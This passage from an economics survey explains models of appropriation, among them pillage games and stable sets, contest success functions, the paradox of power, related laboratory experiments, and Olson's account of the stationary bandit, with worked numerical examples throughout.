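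In the three-agent example, the stable set consists of nine allocations, the six in the core plus the three orderings of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). It is internally stable because, in any move from one member of the set to another, the agents who would gain are no more powerful than those who would lose. For instance, to move from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) to (1, 0, 0), agent 1 would have to rob both others at once, and together they are as powerful as he is.

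Proving external stability takes three cases. If one agent has more than half the wealth, he can take everything. If the richest agent has exactly half and the others have unequal amounts, the richer of those two can take all the poorer one's wealth, which gives (1/2, 1/2, 0). If everyone has less than half, any two agents can rob the third and end up with half each. At (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), for example, agents 1 and 2 have a combined power of 0.75 against agent 3's 0.25, and both gain by moving to (1/2, 1/2, 0).

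Jordan proved that this game has exactly one stable set for any number of agents, a theorem that Dutta and Vohra (2016) restate in *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability*. This set contains every allocation in which each share is zero or one of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With four agents, it includes (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8).

The theorem narrows the possible outcomes but doesn't determine which one will occur. Starting from (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), any two agents could rob the third, and the model doesn't specify which pair will form. A smooth jungle, by contrast, has a single equilibrium.

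### Bystanders who expect to be next

Agent 1 can rob agent 2 at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) only if agent 3 stands aside. Agent 3 neither gains nor loses from that robbery, but it leaves her with 1/4 against agent 1's 3/4, so he can then rob her too. If she expects this, she will side with agent 2. Their combined power of 1/2 equals agent 1's, so he can take nothing.

This is why Jordan interprets a stable set as a balance of power. Agents 2 and 3 keep their wealth without legal protection because each expects to lose their own wealth if the other is robbed. Rowat and Kerber give Jordan's general result that a set of allocations is stable if and only if, under some consistent expectation about what would follow each robbery, it is exactly the set of allocations that nobody can upset.

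Dutta and Vohra object that this treatment makes agent 1's ability to rob agent 2 depend on what will happen later. They prefer that current holdings alone determine which moves a coalition can make. Under that rule, agent 1 reaches (1, 0, 0) in two steps, and agent 3 does not intervene even though she foresees this. They prove that the stable set for farsighted agents then shrinks to the core. Small holders are therefore safe only if bystanders can act on a forecast. That is plausible for neighbouring states with time to form an alliance, but less so if agent 1 can finish robbing agent 2 before agent 3 can respond.

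Expectations also matter among the robbers. Suppose four agents have 1/4 each, and agents 1 and 2 consider robbing agent 4 and then agent 3. The first robbery would give (3/8, 3/8, 1/4, 0), and the second (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). If both expect to stick to the plan, they go ahead. But after the first robbery, agent 1 could rob agent 3 alone, which would give him 5/8 to agent 2's 3/8, and then rob agent 2 as well. If agent 2 expects either of them to do this when he can, he can't be sure that he will be the one who benefits, so the equal division stays in place. Dutta and Vohra show that both sets of expectations are consistent, but only the second satisfies their stricter test, which requires that no member of a coalition could have done better with a different move.

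The table shows which four-agent allocations survive under each approach, leaving out reorderings.

| Allocation | Core, and farsighted stable set of Dutta and Vohra | Stable set of Jordan | Stricter test of Dutta and Vohra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | No | Yes | No |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | No | Yes | No |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | No | Yes | Yes |

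The agents, their wealth and the power function are the same in every column. Only the assumptions about foresight and who responds to it differ, so predicting a distribution of wealth with a pillage game also requires evidence about those assumptions.

### Wealth, numbers and champions

The choice of power function matters at least as much. The next table gives the stable sets for three agents under five functions that Rowat and Kerber discuss, again leaving out reorderings.

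| Power of a coalition | Stable set |
|---|---|
| Total wealth | (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) |
| Sum of the square roots of members' wealth | (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |
| Wealth of the richest member | (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Number of members, with wealth as a tiebreaker | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| (Number of members)^α × (total wealth)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1 | None exists |

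If a coalition's power is the sum of the square roots of its members' wealth, two small fortunes produce more power than one fortune of the same total size. Agent 1 therefore needs two thirds of the wealth to balance two agents with a sixth each. If only the richest member's wealth counts, joining forces adds no power, and agents with equal wealth can't rob each other however many of them there are.

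When a larger group always has more power than a smaller one, any two agents can rob the third, so the core is empty. At (1/2, 1/2, 0), agents 2 and 3 could rob agent 1, but agent 2 already has half and will help only if he gains. Suppose they move to (0, 0.6, 0.4). Agents 1 and 3 can then rob agent 2 and move to (1/2, 0, 1/2), which leaves him with nothing. If agent 2 expects this, he will not help rob agent 1.

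*Stable sets in majority pillage games* (Jordan and Obadia, 2015) studies this last game for larger groups. To take something, a coalition needs only a majority of the players who would gain or lose, not of all players. With an odd number of players, exactly one stable set treats all players alike. In it, the smallest possible majority shares everything equally, so with five players, three of them have a third each. With an even number of players, four or more, no stable set treats all players alike.

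Rowat and Kerber also prove a more general result for three agents. They assume that power doesn't depend on the agents' identities, that it changes continuously with wealth, and that a coalition always becomes more powerful when it adds a member who has some power alone. Under these conditions, a game has at most one stable set, which contains at most 15 allocations. The result does not guarantee that a stable set exists.

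### Agents of unequal strength

Most work on pillage games assumes that agents with the same wealth are equally powerful, which is rarely true of real rivals. In *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) drop this assumption because they want a theory that researchers can test on data. They mention China's Three Kingdoms period and the division of shares among a company's founders as possible three-agent cases.

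They give each agent i an intrinsic strength v_i that nobody can take away. A coalition's power is the sum of its members' wealth and intrinsic strength:

π(C, w) = Σ (w_i + v_i), summed over the members of C.

With three or more agents, the core can contain only allocations in which one agent owns everything or two agents share the wealth so that their power is equal. When agents i and j share it this way, agent i holds (1 − v_i + v_j)/2, where v_i is agent i's intrinsic strength. If agent 1 has an intrinsic strength of 0.4 and agent 2 has none, agent 1 holds 0.3 and agent 2 holds 0.7. The intrinsically stronger agent has less wealth because he needs less to defend himself.

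For three agents, Kerber and colleagues find eight possible cores, none with more than six allocations. For each set of strengths, there is either one stable set or none. If the core is empty, the only possible stable set consists of the three allocations in which two agents each hold half the wealth. This set is stable as long as the gap between the strongest and weakest agents' intrinsic strengths is at most 1/2. With strengths of 2, 1.8 and 1.6, for example, the gap is 0.4, so the set is stable. With strengths of 2.2, 1.8 and 1.6, there is no stable set, because the strongest agent can rob the weakest even when the strongest has no wealth and the weakest has half (2.2 is more than 1.6 + 0.5).

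The pattern is stranger when only agent 1 has any intrinsic strength.

| Intrinsic strength of agent 1 | Number of allocations in the stable set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| More than 0 but less than 1/3 | No stable set |
| From 1/3 to just under 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 |
| More than 1 | 1 (agent 1 owns everything) |

A small advantage can leave the game without a stable set. Suppose agent 1 has an intrinsic strength of 0.2. At (0.05, 0.6, 0.35), agent 2's power of 0.6 equals that of the other two combined. Agent 3 has a power of 0.35 to agent 1's 0.25, so she can take some or all of his wealth. The allocations in which she takes more dominate those in which she takes less, so internal stability allows at most one of them into a stable set. External stability requires it to be the one in which she takes everything, (0, 0.6, 0.4), because no other allocation that could be in a stable set dominates the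 rest. But agent 2 can then rob agent 3 and reach (0, 1, 0), which is in the core and therefore in every stable set. So (0, 0.6, 0.4) can't be in a stable set, and no stable set exists. If agent 1's intrinsic strength is at least 1/3, he is never weaker than agent 3 when agent 2's power equals that of the other two combined, so this problem does not arise.

Kerber and colleagues conclude that stable sets often fail to exist in these games, so the theory makes no testable prediction for many combinations of strengths. They suggest that power functions in which wealth doesn't simply add up may work better. The failure means only that this solution concept gives no answer, not that conflict would be endless. But it is a drawback of allowing coalitions, because a jungle with a complete ranking and bounded wants always has an equilibrium.

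### When strength stays fixed

Other coalition models keep each agent's strength fixed, as the jungle does. Dutta and Vohra discuss one by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues about struggles inside a ruling group. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's total strength can permanently expel the rest. A subgroup of the survivors may then expel others in the same way. Those who remain at the end share the prize in proportion to their strength.

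In Dutta and Vohra's example, the agents have strengths of 2, 4, 6 and 8. A pair cannot last, because the stronger member has more than half of the pair's strength and will expel the weaker. The trio with strengths 2, 4 and 8 can't last either, since 8 is more than half of 14. The other three trios last because no member is strong enough to expel the other two alone, and no two members will join to expel the third, since the weaker of them would be expelled next. Of these, the trio with strengths 2, 4 and 6 has the lowest total, so each of its members gets a larger share than in any other lasting trio. These three expel the agent with strength 8, who gets nothing but would have taken everything in a jungle where nobody's wants were limited.

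*Coalition formation under power relations* (Piccione and Razin, 2009) studies agents who care only about their rank in society. Members of a more powerful coalition rank above members of a less powerful one, and stronger individuals rank higher within each coalition. The model therefore helps explain the kind of ranking that the jungle model takes as given.

Suppose seven agents, numbered from strongest to weakest, are so close in strength that a larger coalition always beats a smaller one. They form the coalitions {1, 3, 5, 7}, {2, 6} and {4}. Agent 2 ranks only fifth, although he is the second-strongest. Agents 3, 5 and 7 could move up by dropping agent 1, since they would still form the largest coalition. But agents 1, 2, 4 and 6 could then combine against them and push them down to the last three places.

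Piccione and Razin call a social order stable if no group can gain from a change without risking a lasting counter-move of this kind. They prove that a stable order always exists, whereas the core is empty when there are more than six agents of nearly equal strength. The existence of a stable order depends partly on another assumption about what happens after a group acts, namely that its members can't take part in the counter-move that immediately follows.

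Some orders are stable whatever the agents' exact strengths, provided the individual ranking stays the same and larger groups inherit the advantages of the smaller groups that make them up. One way to build such an order is to put every second agent, starting with the strongest, in the top coalition, then repeat with those who remain. In the seven-agent example, the top coalition contains agents 1, 3, 5 and 7. It can beat all the others together, because agent 1 is stronger than agent 2, agent 3 than agent 4, and agent 5 than agent 6, and agent 7 adds further strength. The order depends heavily on agent 1. If agent 1 disappears, the same procedure puts agents 2, 4 and 6 on top, and agents 3, 5 and 7 lose their places.

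### Reallocations that shift power

Production also creates a difficulty, because giving a resource to its best user may make that user too powerful. Jordan (2009), in *Power and efficiency in production pillage games*, gives the example of land reform. Moving land to better farmers may increase total output, but it may also take away the power the original owners need to secure compensation, so they will block the reform.

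Suppose two agents have 6 fields each and power depends on land. Agent 1 grows 1 bushel per field and agent 2 grows 3, so together they produce 24. Moving one field to agent 2 would raise output to 26, and agent 2 could give agent 1 a bushel to replace the lost harvest and still gain 2. But agent 2 would then have 7 fields to agent 1's 5, and could take the remaining fields instead of handing over the bushel. Agent 1 therefore keeps the field, and output stays at 24.

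Jordan finds that the balance of power is usually too easily upset to support every efficient allocation. In the jungle with production, by contrast, giving a resource to someone else doesn't change the power ranking, so the strongest agent can let anyone use it without risking its position.

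## Adding costs and resistance: contest models and their experimental tests

In jungle models and pillage games, the stronger side always takes what it wants, without using up any resources. In contest models, each side chooses how many resources to put into conflict, neither recovers them, and the side that puts in more may still lose. Agents therefore gain strength by giving up other uses of their resources.

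### From arms to a chance of winning

A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's spending on conflict into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. The most common one comes from Gordon Tullock's 1980 work on rent-seeking, the pursuit of political favours. If the two sides spend G1 and G2, side 1 wins with probability

p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m).

The parameter m measures decisiveness, or how much a lead in spending improves the chance of winning. A side that spends twice as much as its rival wins with probability 0.59 if m is 0.5, 0.67 if m is 1, and 0.89 if m is 3. As m grows without limit, the bigger spender's probability of winning approaches 1.

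*Economics of Conflict* describes how to derive this formula from chance events. Each side's performance in battle is its spending multiplied by a random factor, and the side that performs better wins. If the random factor has a suitable distribution, the chance of winning has exactly Tullock's form. A higher m means that luck matters less.

Tullock's formula treats the two sides alike, but a defender can often do more with the same arms. Modellers account for this advantage by multiplying side 1's term by a number φ between 0 and 1, and side 2's term by 1 − φ. If both sides spend the same amount, side 1 wins with probability φ.

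Economists routinely estimate production functions from data, but the survey, written in 2006, reports no known estimates of this kind for contest success functions. In the survey and elsewhere, modellers chose formulas because they were plausible and mathematically convenient.

### Two rivals and a prize of 100

Suppose Ann and Ben compete for a prize worth 100, decisiveness is 1, and both care only about their average gain. Ann's expected payoff is

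100 × G1 / (G1 + G2) − G1.

One more unit of spending raises Ann's chance of winning by G2 / (G1 + G2)^2, so she stops where 100 × G2 / (G1 + G2)^2 = 1. Ben stops where 100 × G1 / (G1 + G2)^2 = 1. Both conditions can hold only if Ann and Ben spend the same amount G, which gives 100 / (4G) = 1 and therefore G = 25. Each wins half the time and so gets 50 on average, or 25 after paying for arms.

Ann and Ben together spend half the value of the prize, and their chances of winning are the same as if neither had spent anything. Both would be better off if they could agree to spend nothing. But if Ben spent nothing, Ann could win the whole prize by spending a tiny amount, so it is not an equilibrium for both to spend nothing.

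For other values of m up to 2, each side spends 25m. If m is 0.5, they spend 12.5 each. If m is 2, they spend 50 each, which together equals the whole prize. Equal rivals therefore lose more as arms become more effective. Ann and Ben would spend the same amounts if they peacefully divided the prize in proportion to their arms, because they would still have to buy the arms.

They spend less when one has an advantage. If Ann is a defender with φ = 0.7, both spend 21. After paying for arms, she has 49 on average and Ben has 9. If φ is 0.99, both spend just under 1 and Ann ends up with about 98. The jungle model's assumption that taking is free is therefore a good approximation when one side has an overwhelming advantage, but a poor one when the two are closely matched.

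Adding rivals makes the contest more wasteful. With four equal contestants and m = 1, each spends 18.75, for a total of 75, and is left with an average of 6.25 after paying for arms. Suppose instead that they form two pairs, and each pair agrees to split the prize equally if it wins. Each member then gains only half of what her spending wins for the pair, so she spends just 6.25, and the total falls to 25.

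The pairs save resources even if they can't keep that agreement. If the winning pair will fight over the prize, each member expects only 25. The four spend 12.5 in total on the first contest and the two winners spend 50 on the second, for a total of 62.5, which is still less than 75. *Economics of Conflict* reports the same tendency more generally, but finds that putting everyone in one group is usually not the best arrangement if managing conflict inside the group uses up resources.

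### Surrender and disarmament

In Tullock's formula, only the ratio of the two sides' spending matters. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which only the difference matters:

p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G2 − G1))).

Here k measures decisiveness. Under this formula, spending 20 against 10 gives the same chance of winning as spending 120 against 110, whereas under Tullock's it gives the same chance as spending 200 against 100.

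In the difference formula, a side that spends nothing still has some chance of winning, or keeps some share of the prize. Hirshleifer defends this because even a victor who meets no resistance must spend effort to find the spoils and carry them off. He thinks the ratio formula suits battles on open ground between well-informed sides whose weapons don't lose effectiveness. He thinks the difference formula suits conflicts where the losers have places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted.

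The choice of formula determines whether peace is possible. Suppose the prize is again 100 and k is 0.04. If neither side has any arms, the first unit Ann buys raises her chance of winning by one percentage point. That is worth 1, which is what the unit costs, and later units are worth less. So neither Ann nor Ben has a reason to arm. Both spend nothing and expect 50, whereas with Tullock's formula and m = 1 they spend 25 each.

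One side may also give up. Hirshleifer's example keeps k at 0.04 but makes the prize worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66, and the other spends nothing. The first side wins with probability 0.933, and its expected payoff is about 307 after paying for arms. The second side's expected payoff is 6.7, and would be lower if it spent anything. Like the jungle occupant who leaves without a fight, the second side doesn't resist, but it doesn't lose everything.

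A modeller who uses Tullock's formula rules out disarmament and unresisted surrender as equilibria before making any assumptions about the rivals.

### Producing or fighting

Contestants often fight over things they have produced themselves. In 1954, Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between producing and taking. According to *Economics of Conflict*, other economists paid little attention until Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman led a revival of the subject decades later.

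Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 units of labour between them, and each unit can produce either one unit of food or one unit of arms. The winner of the contest takes all the food, including what the loser grew. If decisiveness is 1, Ann's expected payoff is

G1 / (G1 + G2) × (100 − G1 − G2).

An extra unit of arms improves her chance of winning but also reduces the amount of food by one unit, which matters to her only if she wins. If S is the total labour put into arms and F is the food produced, her gain and loss balance when G2 × F = G1 × S, and Ben's balance when G1 × F = G2 × S. Both conditions hold only if G1 = G2, which makes F equal to S, so half the labour goes into arms. Each side puts 25 units of labour into arms, they produce 50 units of food, and each gets 25 on average.

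This calculation doesn't use the amount of labour each side started with. If Ann has 70 units and Ben has 30, both still put 25 into arms, which is 36% of Ann's labour and 83% of Ben's, and each gets 25 units of food. Ben arms so heavily because an extra unit of arms improves his chance as much as it would improve Ann's, and requires giving up the same amount of food.

Hirshleifer (1991) gave this result its name in *The Paradox of Power*. Poorer contenders often gain ground through conflict because they have reason to fight harder, although one might expect the strong to grow stronger. He suggests this is one reason political struggles can redistribute income from rich to poor. The two sides end up equal in the strong form of the paradox, while the gap only narrows in the weak form.

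The poorer side improves its relative position but may still end up worse off than under secure property. If Ann and Ben could each have kept what they grew, they would have had 70 and 30. With conflict they have 25 each, so Ann loses 45 and Ben loses 5. Compared with secure property, neither has extracted anything on balance, because arms have used up more than either could take.

### When the richer side stays ahead

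The strong form of the paradox holds only if the poorer side has enough resources to put as much into arms as it wants. With a decisiveness of 1, if Ben has less than 25 units, he can't match what Ann puts into arms. He puts in everything he has, and she chooses her best response.

| Starting resources, Ann and Ben | Spent on arms | Food produced | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
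| 70 and 30 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
| 80 and 20 | 24.7 and 20 | 55.3 | 30.6 and 24.7 |
| 90 and 10 | 21.6 and 10 | 68.4 | 46.8 and 21.6 |

With 20 units, Ben gets less than Ann but more than the 20 he could have grown in safety. With 10, he gets more than twice what he could have grown in safety. In this model, a very poor agent gains from insecure property, while a moderately poor one loses.

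Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only if conflict is decisive enough. In the next table, the starting resources stay at 70 and 30 while the decisiveness varies.

| Decisiveness | Spent on arms | Average income | Ann's income divided by Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7 and 16.7 | 33.3 and 33.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 1 |
| 3 | 36.3 and 30 | 21.5 and 12.1 | 1.8 |
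| 4 | 37.6 and 30 | 23.1 and 9.4 | 2.5 |

Ann started with 2.3 times as much as Ben. The gap ends up narrower than that at a decisiveness of 3 and wider at 4. In this version, high decisiveness favours Ann only because Ben then wants to buy more arms than he can afford, which happens once decisiveness exceeds 1.5. If both could afford the arms they wanted, they would still end up equal.

Differences in productivity can reverse the ranking. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 50 units of labour. Each unit can make one unit of arms, or it can grow food, 4 units if it is Ann's and 1 if it is Ben's. With decisiveness of 1, Ann puts 20.8 units of labour into arms and Ben puts in 41.7. He wins two thirds of the time and gets an average of 83.3 units of food, while she gets 41.7. With secure property, she would have had 200 and he would have had 50. The more productive agent does worse here because she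 gives up more food for each unit of arms, and so arms less.

These results also depend on how the two sides' work combines. In the examples, each side grows food separately and the model adds up the two harvests. *Economics of Conflict* notes that rivals with unequal resources need not end up equal when each additional unit of work adds less to output than the last.

### The choice between producing and taking in the laboratory

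*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested this model in 24 experiments with 279 people. Subjects divided their resources between producing and taking. Some kept the same partner throughout, and others got a random new one each round. In the example above, purely self-interested subjects would spend 25 on arms, while fully cooperative ones would spend nothing and have twice the income.

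Subjects' choices were overwhelmingly closer to the self-interested equilibrium, though usually somewhat more cooperative than the theory predicts. Subjects with fixed partners cooperated more. Choices were also further from the equilibrium in the sixteenth round than overall, and when one partner departed from it, the other tended to as well. Durham and colleagues interpret this as subjects learning to cooperate. The experiments also supported the paradox of power.

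These results support the assumption that people arm when it benefits them individually, even though both sides would gain from restraint. They give weaker support for applying the equilibrium of a one-off contest to rivals who meet repeatedly. They can't show whether real conflicts follow Tullock's formula, because an experimenter has to build some contest success function into the rules.

### Armed settlement and war

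Once both sides have armed, they can still divide the output without fighting. *Economics of Conflict* argues that a settlement is attractive in the short run because war is destructive, people dislike risk, and the two sides may produce more by working together.

Both sides may nevertheless prefer war if the winner gains a lasting advantage. Suppose Ann and Ben contest 100 units of food every year. In peace, they each spend 25 on arms and split the food equally, leaving 25 each. A war this year would destroy 40 units, and the winner would take the remaining 60. The winner would also get all 100 in every later year and no longer need arms. If each is equally likely to win, war lowers their average income after arms spending from 25 to 5 this year, a loss of 20, but raises it from 25 to 50 in each later year, a gain of 25. Even if only one later year counts, both prefer war as long as they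 value its income at more than 80% of this year's. Caring more about the future therefore makes war more attractive here, although it often helps people cooperate in other situations.

Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, studied settlement in the laboratory. Subjects chose between production and protection and then bargained, knowing that if they failed to agree, the winner of a contest would take everything. Clarke and Sopher varied the subjects' starting resources and the contest success function. Most subjects spent too much preparing for disagreement, yet many compromised even when fighting would have been more profitable.

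In contest models, the same calculation of gain determines both arming and fighting, but this experiment suggests that people treat the two decisions differently. A model fitted to how much people arm would therefore predict too much open conflict. The over-investment contrasts with the behaviour of Durham and colleagues' subjects, who leaned towards cooperation, so the size of the error probably depends on the details of the game.

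### Victims who destroy what they would lose

A victim who can't win may still be able to make taking less profitable. Ronald Bosman and Frans van Winden's power-to-take game isolates this kind of resistance. One player announces what share of the other's income she will take. The victim can then destroy some or all of his own income before the taker collects her share of what is left.

Suppose the victim has 100 and the taker announces a share of 90%. The victim keeps 10 if he destroys nothing and 0 if he destroys everything. A victim who cares only about money therefore never destroys anything as long as the taker leaves him something, and a taker who knows this will take almost everything. In Bosman and van Winden's experiment, however, some victims destroyed their income.

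The threat of destruction limits what a self-interested taker should demand. If victims always accept a demand for 60% of their income but might destroy all of it when faced with a demand for 80%, the taker gains from the higher demand only if they destroy it less than a quarter of the time. The taker therefore has to estimate how angry the victim will be as well as who is stronger. The jungle and pillage models assume that a weaker agent who can't keep a resource will let the stronger one have it intact, and the threat of destruction undermines that assumption. The assumption is safer for land, which is harder for victims to ruin than crops or their own work.

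### Power that accumulates

In the models so far, arms last for one contest. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) treats power as an asset that family lines build up and pass on. Each generation inherits its predecessor's power, less some decay, and decides how much to add. The families then compete for a fixed amount of resources under Hirshleifer's difference formula. Building power quickly costs disproportionately more, and each family can hold only up to a maximum amount.

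An extra unit of power raises a family's chance of winning most when the contest is close. If that chance is p and decisiveness is λ, it rises at a rate of λ × p × (1 − p) as the family adds power. This rate is λ/4 when p is 0.5, but only 0.09λ when p is 0.1 or 0.9. Families that start with similar power therefore keep adding to it until they all reach the maximum. If one starts far ahead, the others gain too little from trying to catch up, so they let their power decline. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

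Papazyan shows that a lasting distribution of power must take one of three forms: all families hold the same amount (either the maximum or nothing), several hold the maximum and the rest hold nothing, or one family holds all the power. More than one of these can be stable in the same society, and the starting distribution then determines which one emerges.

Whether families keep their power also depends on how many there are. In Papazyan's numerical illustration, λ is 2.5, and a family at the maximum keeps its power only if more power would raise its chance of winning at a rate above 0.2. With three equal families, p is 1/3 and the rate is 0.56, so all three stay at the maximum. With twelve equal families, p is 1/12 and the rate is 0.19, so they let their power decline. But if one of the twelve holds the maximum and the others hold nothing, the powerful family wins with probability 0.53 and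 its rate is 0.62, so it keeps its power. Each of the others has a chance of about 0.04 and would gain too little from building power to start.

Papazyan concludes that in a sufficiently large society, unchecked competition puts power in the hands of a few. This gives a formal basis to the "iron law of oligarchy" that the sociologist Robert Michels proposed a century ago. But all twelve families could also end up with no power, which Papazyan treats as a trivial case. The oligarchy result depends on each generation ignoring its descendants. If the players are patient enough, the only lasting outcome is for everyone to hold the maximum amount of power.

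The paradox of power is the opposite result, and it arises partly from the use of Tullock's formula. When decisiveness is 1 in that formula, the side with fewer arms gains more from an extra unit than the side with more, which helps it catch up. In the difference formula with two rivals, both sides gain the same amount from an extra unit, and that amount shrinks as the gap between them widens. So whether a model predicts that power will spread or concentrate depends heavily on a formula that modellers usually choose without estimating it from data.

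In an experiment described in *Ruling the Roost*, six players competed for chickens under two sets of rules. With patronage, winning chickens made a player more likely to win others later. The top player won almost half of them on average, and the bottom player won 2%. Without patronage, winning a chicken made later wins less likely, and the top player's average share was 20% and the bottom player's was 13%. The experiment supports the idea that small early leads can grow when gains add to power, but the gap under patronage was smaller than the theory predicted, which suggests that models of this process exaggerate its effect.

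### A strong agent who prevents theft

Costs can also lead an agent who would otherwise rob others to protect them. In *The Emergence of Enforcement*, Anderlini, Felli and Piccione (2024) start from a jungle, but assume that the cost of taking rises with the total taken and is lower when the target has already taken from others. Agents must choose beforehand between cooperating, which increases their resources, and preparing to take.

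In their example, agents 2 and 3 each have 100, or 110 if both cooperate. Agent 2 is stronger. If he prepares to take, his best plan is to take 80 from agent 3 at a cost of 60. He ends up with 120, more than the 110 he would get by cooperating, so the two don't cooperate and agent 3 is left with 20.

Now add agent 1, who is stronger than both. If agents 2 and 3 cooperate, agent 1 takes 40 from each at a total cost of 60, and they keep 70 each. If agent 2 robs agent 3 instead, he becomes the cheapest target. Agent 1 then takes 120 from him at a cost of 75. Agent 2 has his original 100 plus the 80 he took, minus the cost of 60 and the 120 he lost, which leaves him with nothing. He therefore prefers to cooperate. (Anderlini and colleagues give the two costs as 40 and 60, but their own formula gives 60 and 75. The conclusion is the same either way.)

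Agent 1 has not promised to protect anyone and only takes the resources that are easiest to take. Even so, when agent 3 has two stronger agents above him instead of one, his holdings rise from 20 to 70, while agent 2's fall from 120 to 70. Anderlini and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which only the strongest agent takes exists whenever there are enough agents, one of them is stronger than all the rest, and taking would otherwise yield more than cooperating. The ranking among the others doesn't matter for this result. However, when one agent has many others directly below it, there can also be equilibria with widespread theft.

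The result depends on the assumption that stolen wealth makes its holder easier to rob. This is plausible for goods that people can store and carry. Anderlini and colleagues cite historical research by Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, who found that growing cereals led to complex states, whereas hierarchies were unlikely to emerge where productive roots and tubers were available. But a thief could also spend the proceeds on defence, which would make him harder to rob. Anderlini and colleagues leave this out because they want to explain how enforcement began, before societies could organise elaborate defences. In a society that already has such defences, the deterrent to theft could disappear.

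In experiments on Hobbesian anarchy, John Duffy and Minseong Kim, and separately Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson, also studied groups in which people can produce or plunder and no outside authority protects property. Unlike in a two-person contest, a plunderer in a group can choose among several victims, so one producer's spending on defence may protect her only by diverting the plunderer to a neighbour.

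## Taking from people who produce: how much a ruler extracts

A taker who plans to come back next year has a reason to leave producers something so that they keep producing, even if nobody could stop him from taking it all. In the jungle model, the strongest agent stops taking only when she has all she wants. The economist Mancur Olson described a ruler who always wants more but still leaves his subjects part of what they produce.

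### Why a bandit settles down

Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) takes its central example from China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits, and defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits. This puzzled Olson at first, because a warlord keeps taking from people long after roving bandits would have left.

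A roving bandit takes everything he can find, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect such visits produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit holds a territory and lets nobody else steal there. If he takes a regular share, his subjects know they will keep the rest, so they have a reason to work and save. He also gains by protecting them from theft and murder, because his income comes from them. Olson argued that most governments of large populations began this way. He thought a voluntary agreement was unlikely, because each person would bear the full burden of their own effort to establish order but receive only a tiny part of the benefit.

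Suppose people produce 100(1 − t) units a year when the ruler takes a fraction t of their output. He then collects 100t(1 − t). Raising the rate by one percentage point brings in another 1 − t units, but output falls by one unit, of which he would have collected t. He stops where the gain equals the loss, at t = 1/2. Output is then 50, he collects 25 and the producers keep 25. At a rate of either 1/4 or 3/4, he would collect only 18.75. (The formula assumes that he has already defeated his rivals, so it leaves out conflict spending.)

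Now suppose nine bandits rob the same people. Each chooses his own share, and none can keep the others out. In equilibrium, each takes a tenth of what people produce, because he ignores the loss his theft causes the other eight. Together they take 90%, so output falls to 10, each bandit gets 1 and the producers keep 1. If one bandit drove out the rest and set a rate of 1/2, he would gain 24 and so would the producers.

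### A stake in what the victims earn

Olson says a ruler has an encompassing interest in a society when he receives a large share of any increase in its income. A ruler who collects half of all output has such an interest, because he bears half of any loss he causes. His interest is stronger if he also earns income in the same economy, for instance from his own land, which he taxes along with everyone else's.

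Suppose the ruler owns a fraction s of private income, meaning the income left after extraction. He then receives

100t(1 − t) + s × 100(1 − t)²,

and his best rate is (1 − 2s) / (2(1 − s)), or zero if s is more than 1/2.

| Ruler's share of private income | Extraction rate | Output | Amount extracted | Ruler's total income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
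| One quarter | 1/3 | 66.7 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| One half | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The ruler ends up with half of output in every row because the formula is a straight line, so he gets more when output is larger. When he owns half of private income, each unit he extracts would lower the value of his own property by at least one unit.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, apply this reasoning to democracy. They prove that a self-interested majority that earns market income redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. If the majority earns a large enough share of market income (one half in the example), it redistributes nothing to itself. They call such a majority a "super-encompassing" interest.

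By the same reasoning, small groups are more destructive. Olson estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity. A group that receives 1% of national income bears only 1% of any loss to society, so it can gain from redistributing another dollar to itself unless that costs society at least $100. Small parties and lobbies often decide what democracies do, so Olson warns against assuming that democracies always redistribute less than dictatorships.

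An encompassing interest also gives the ruler a reason to provide public goods, although fewer than his subjects would want. Suppose the tax rate is 1/2 and a road costing 10 would raise output from 50 to 65. The road is worth building for society, but the ruler would collect only 7.5 more, so he doesn't build it. He would build it if it raised output by more than 20. In general, he spends until his last unit of spending raises output by 1/t, where t is his share of output.

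### Short horizons and ways out

The calculation so far assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power. Once people have brought in a harvest, he can gain in the short run by taking all of it. Suppose they expected a rate of 1/2 and produced 50 units. If he keeps to that rate, he gets 25 this year and in every later year that he is in power. Assume that if he takes all 50, nobody trusts him again and output falls to zero. If he has a probability q of staying in power from each year to the next, keeping to the rate gives him an expected total of 25/(1 − q). This is more than 50 only if q is above 1/2, so a ruler who is more likely than not to fall within a year takes everything.

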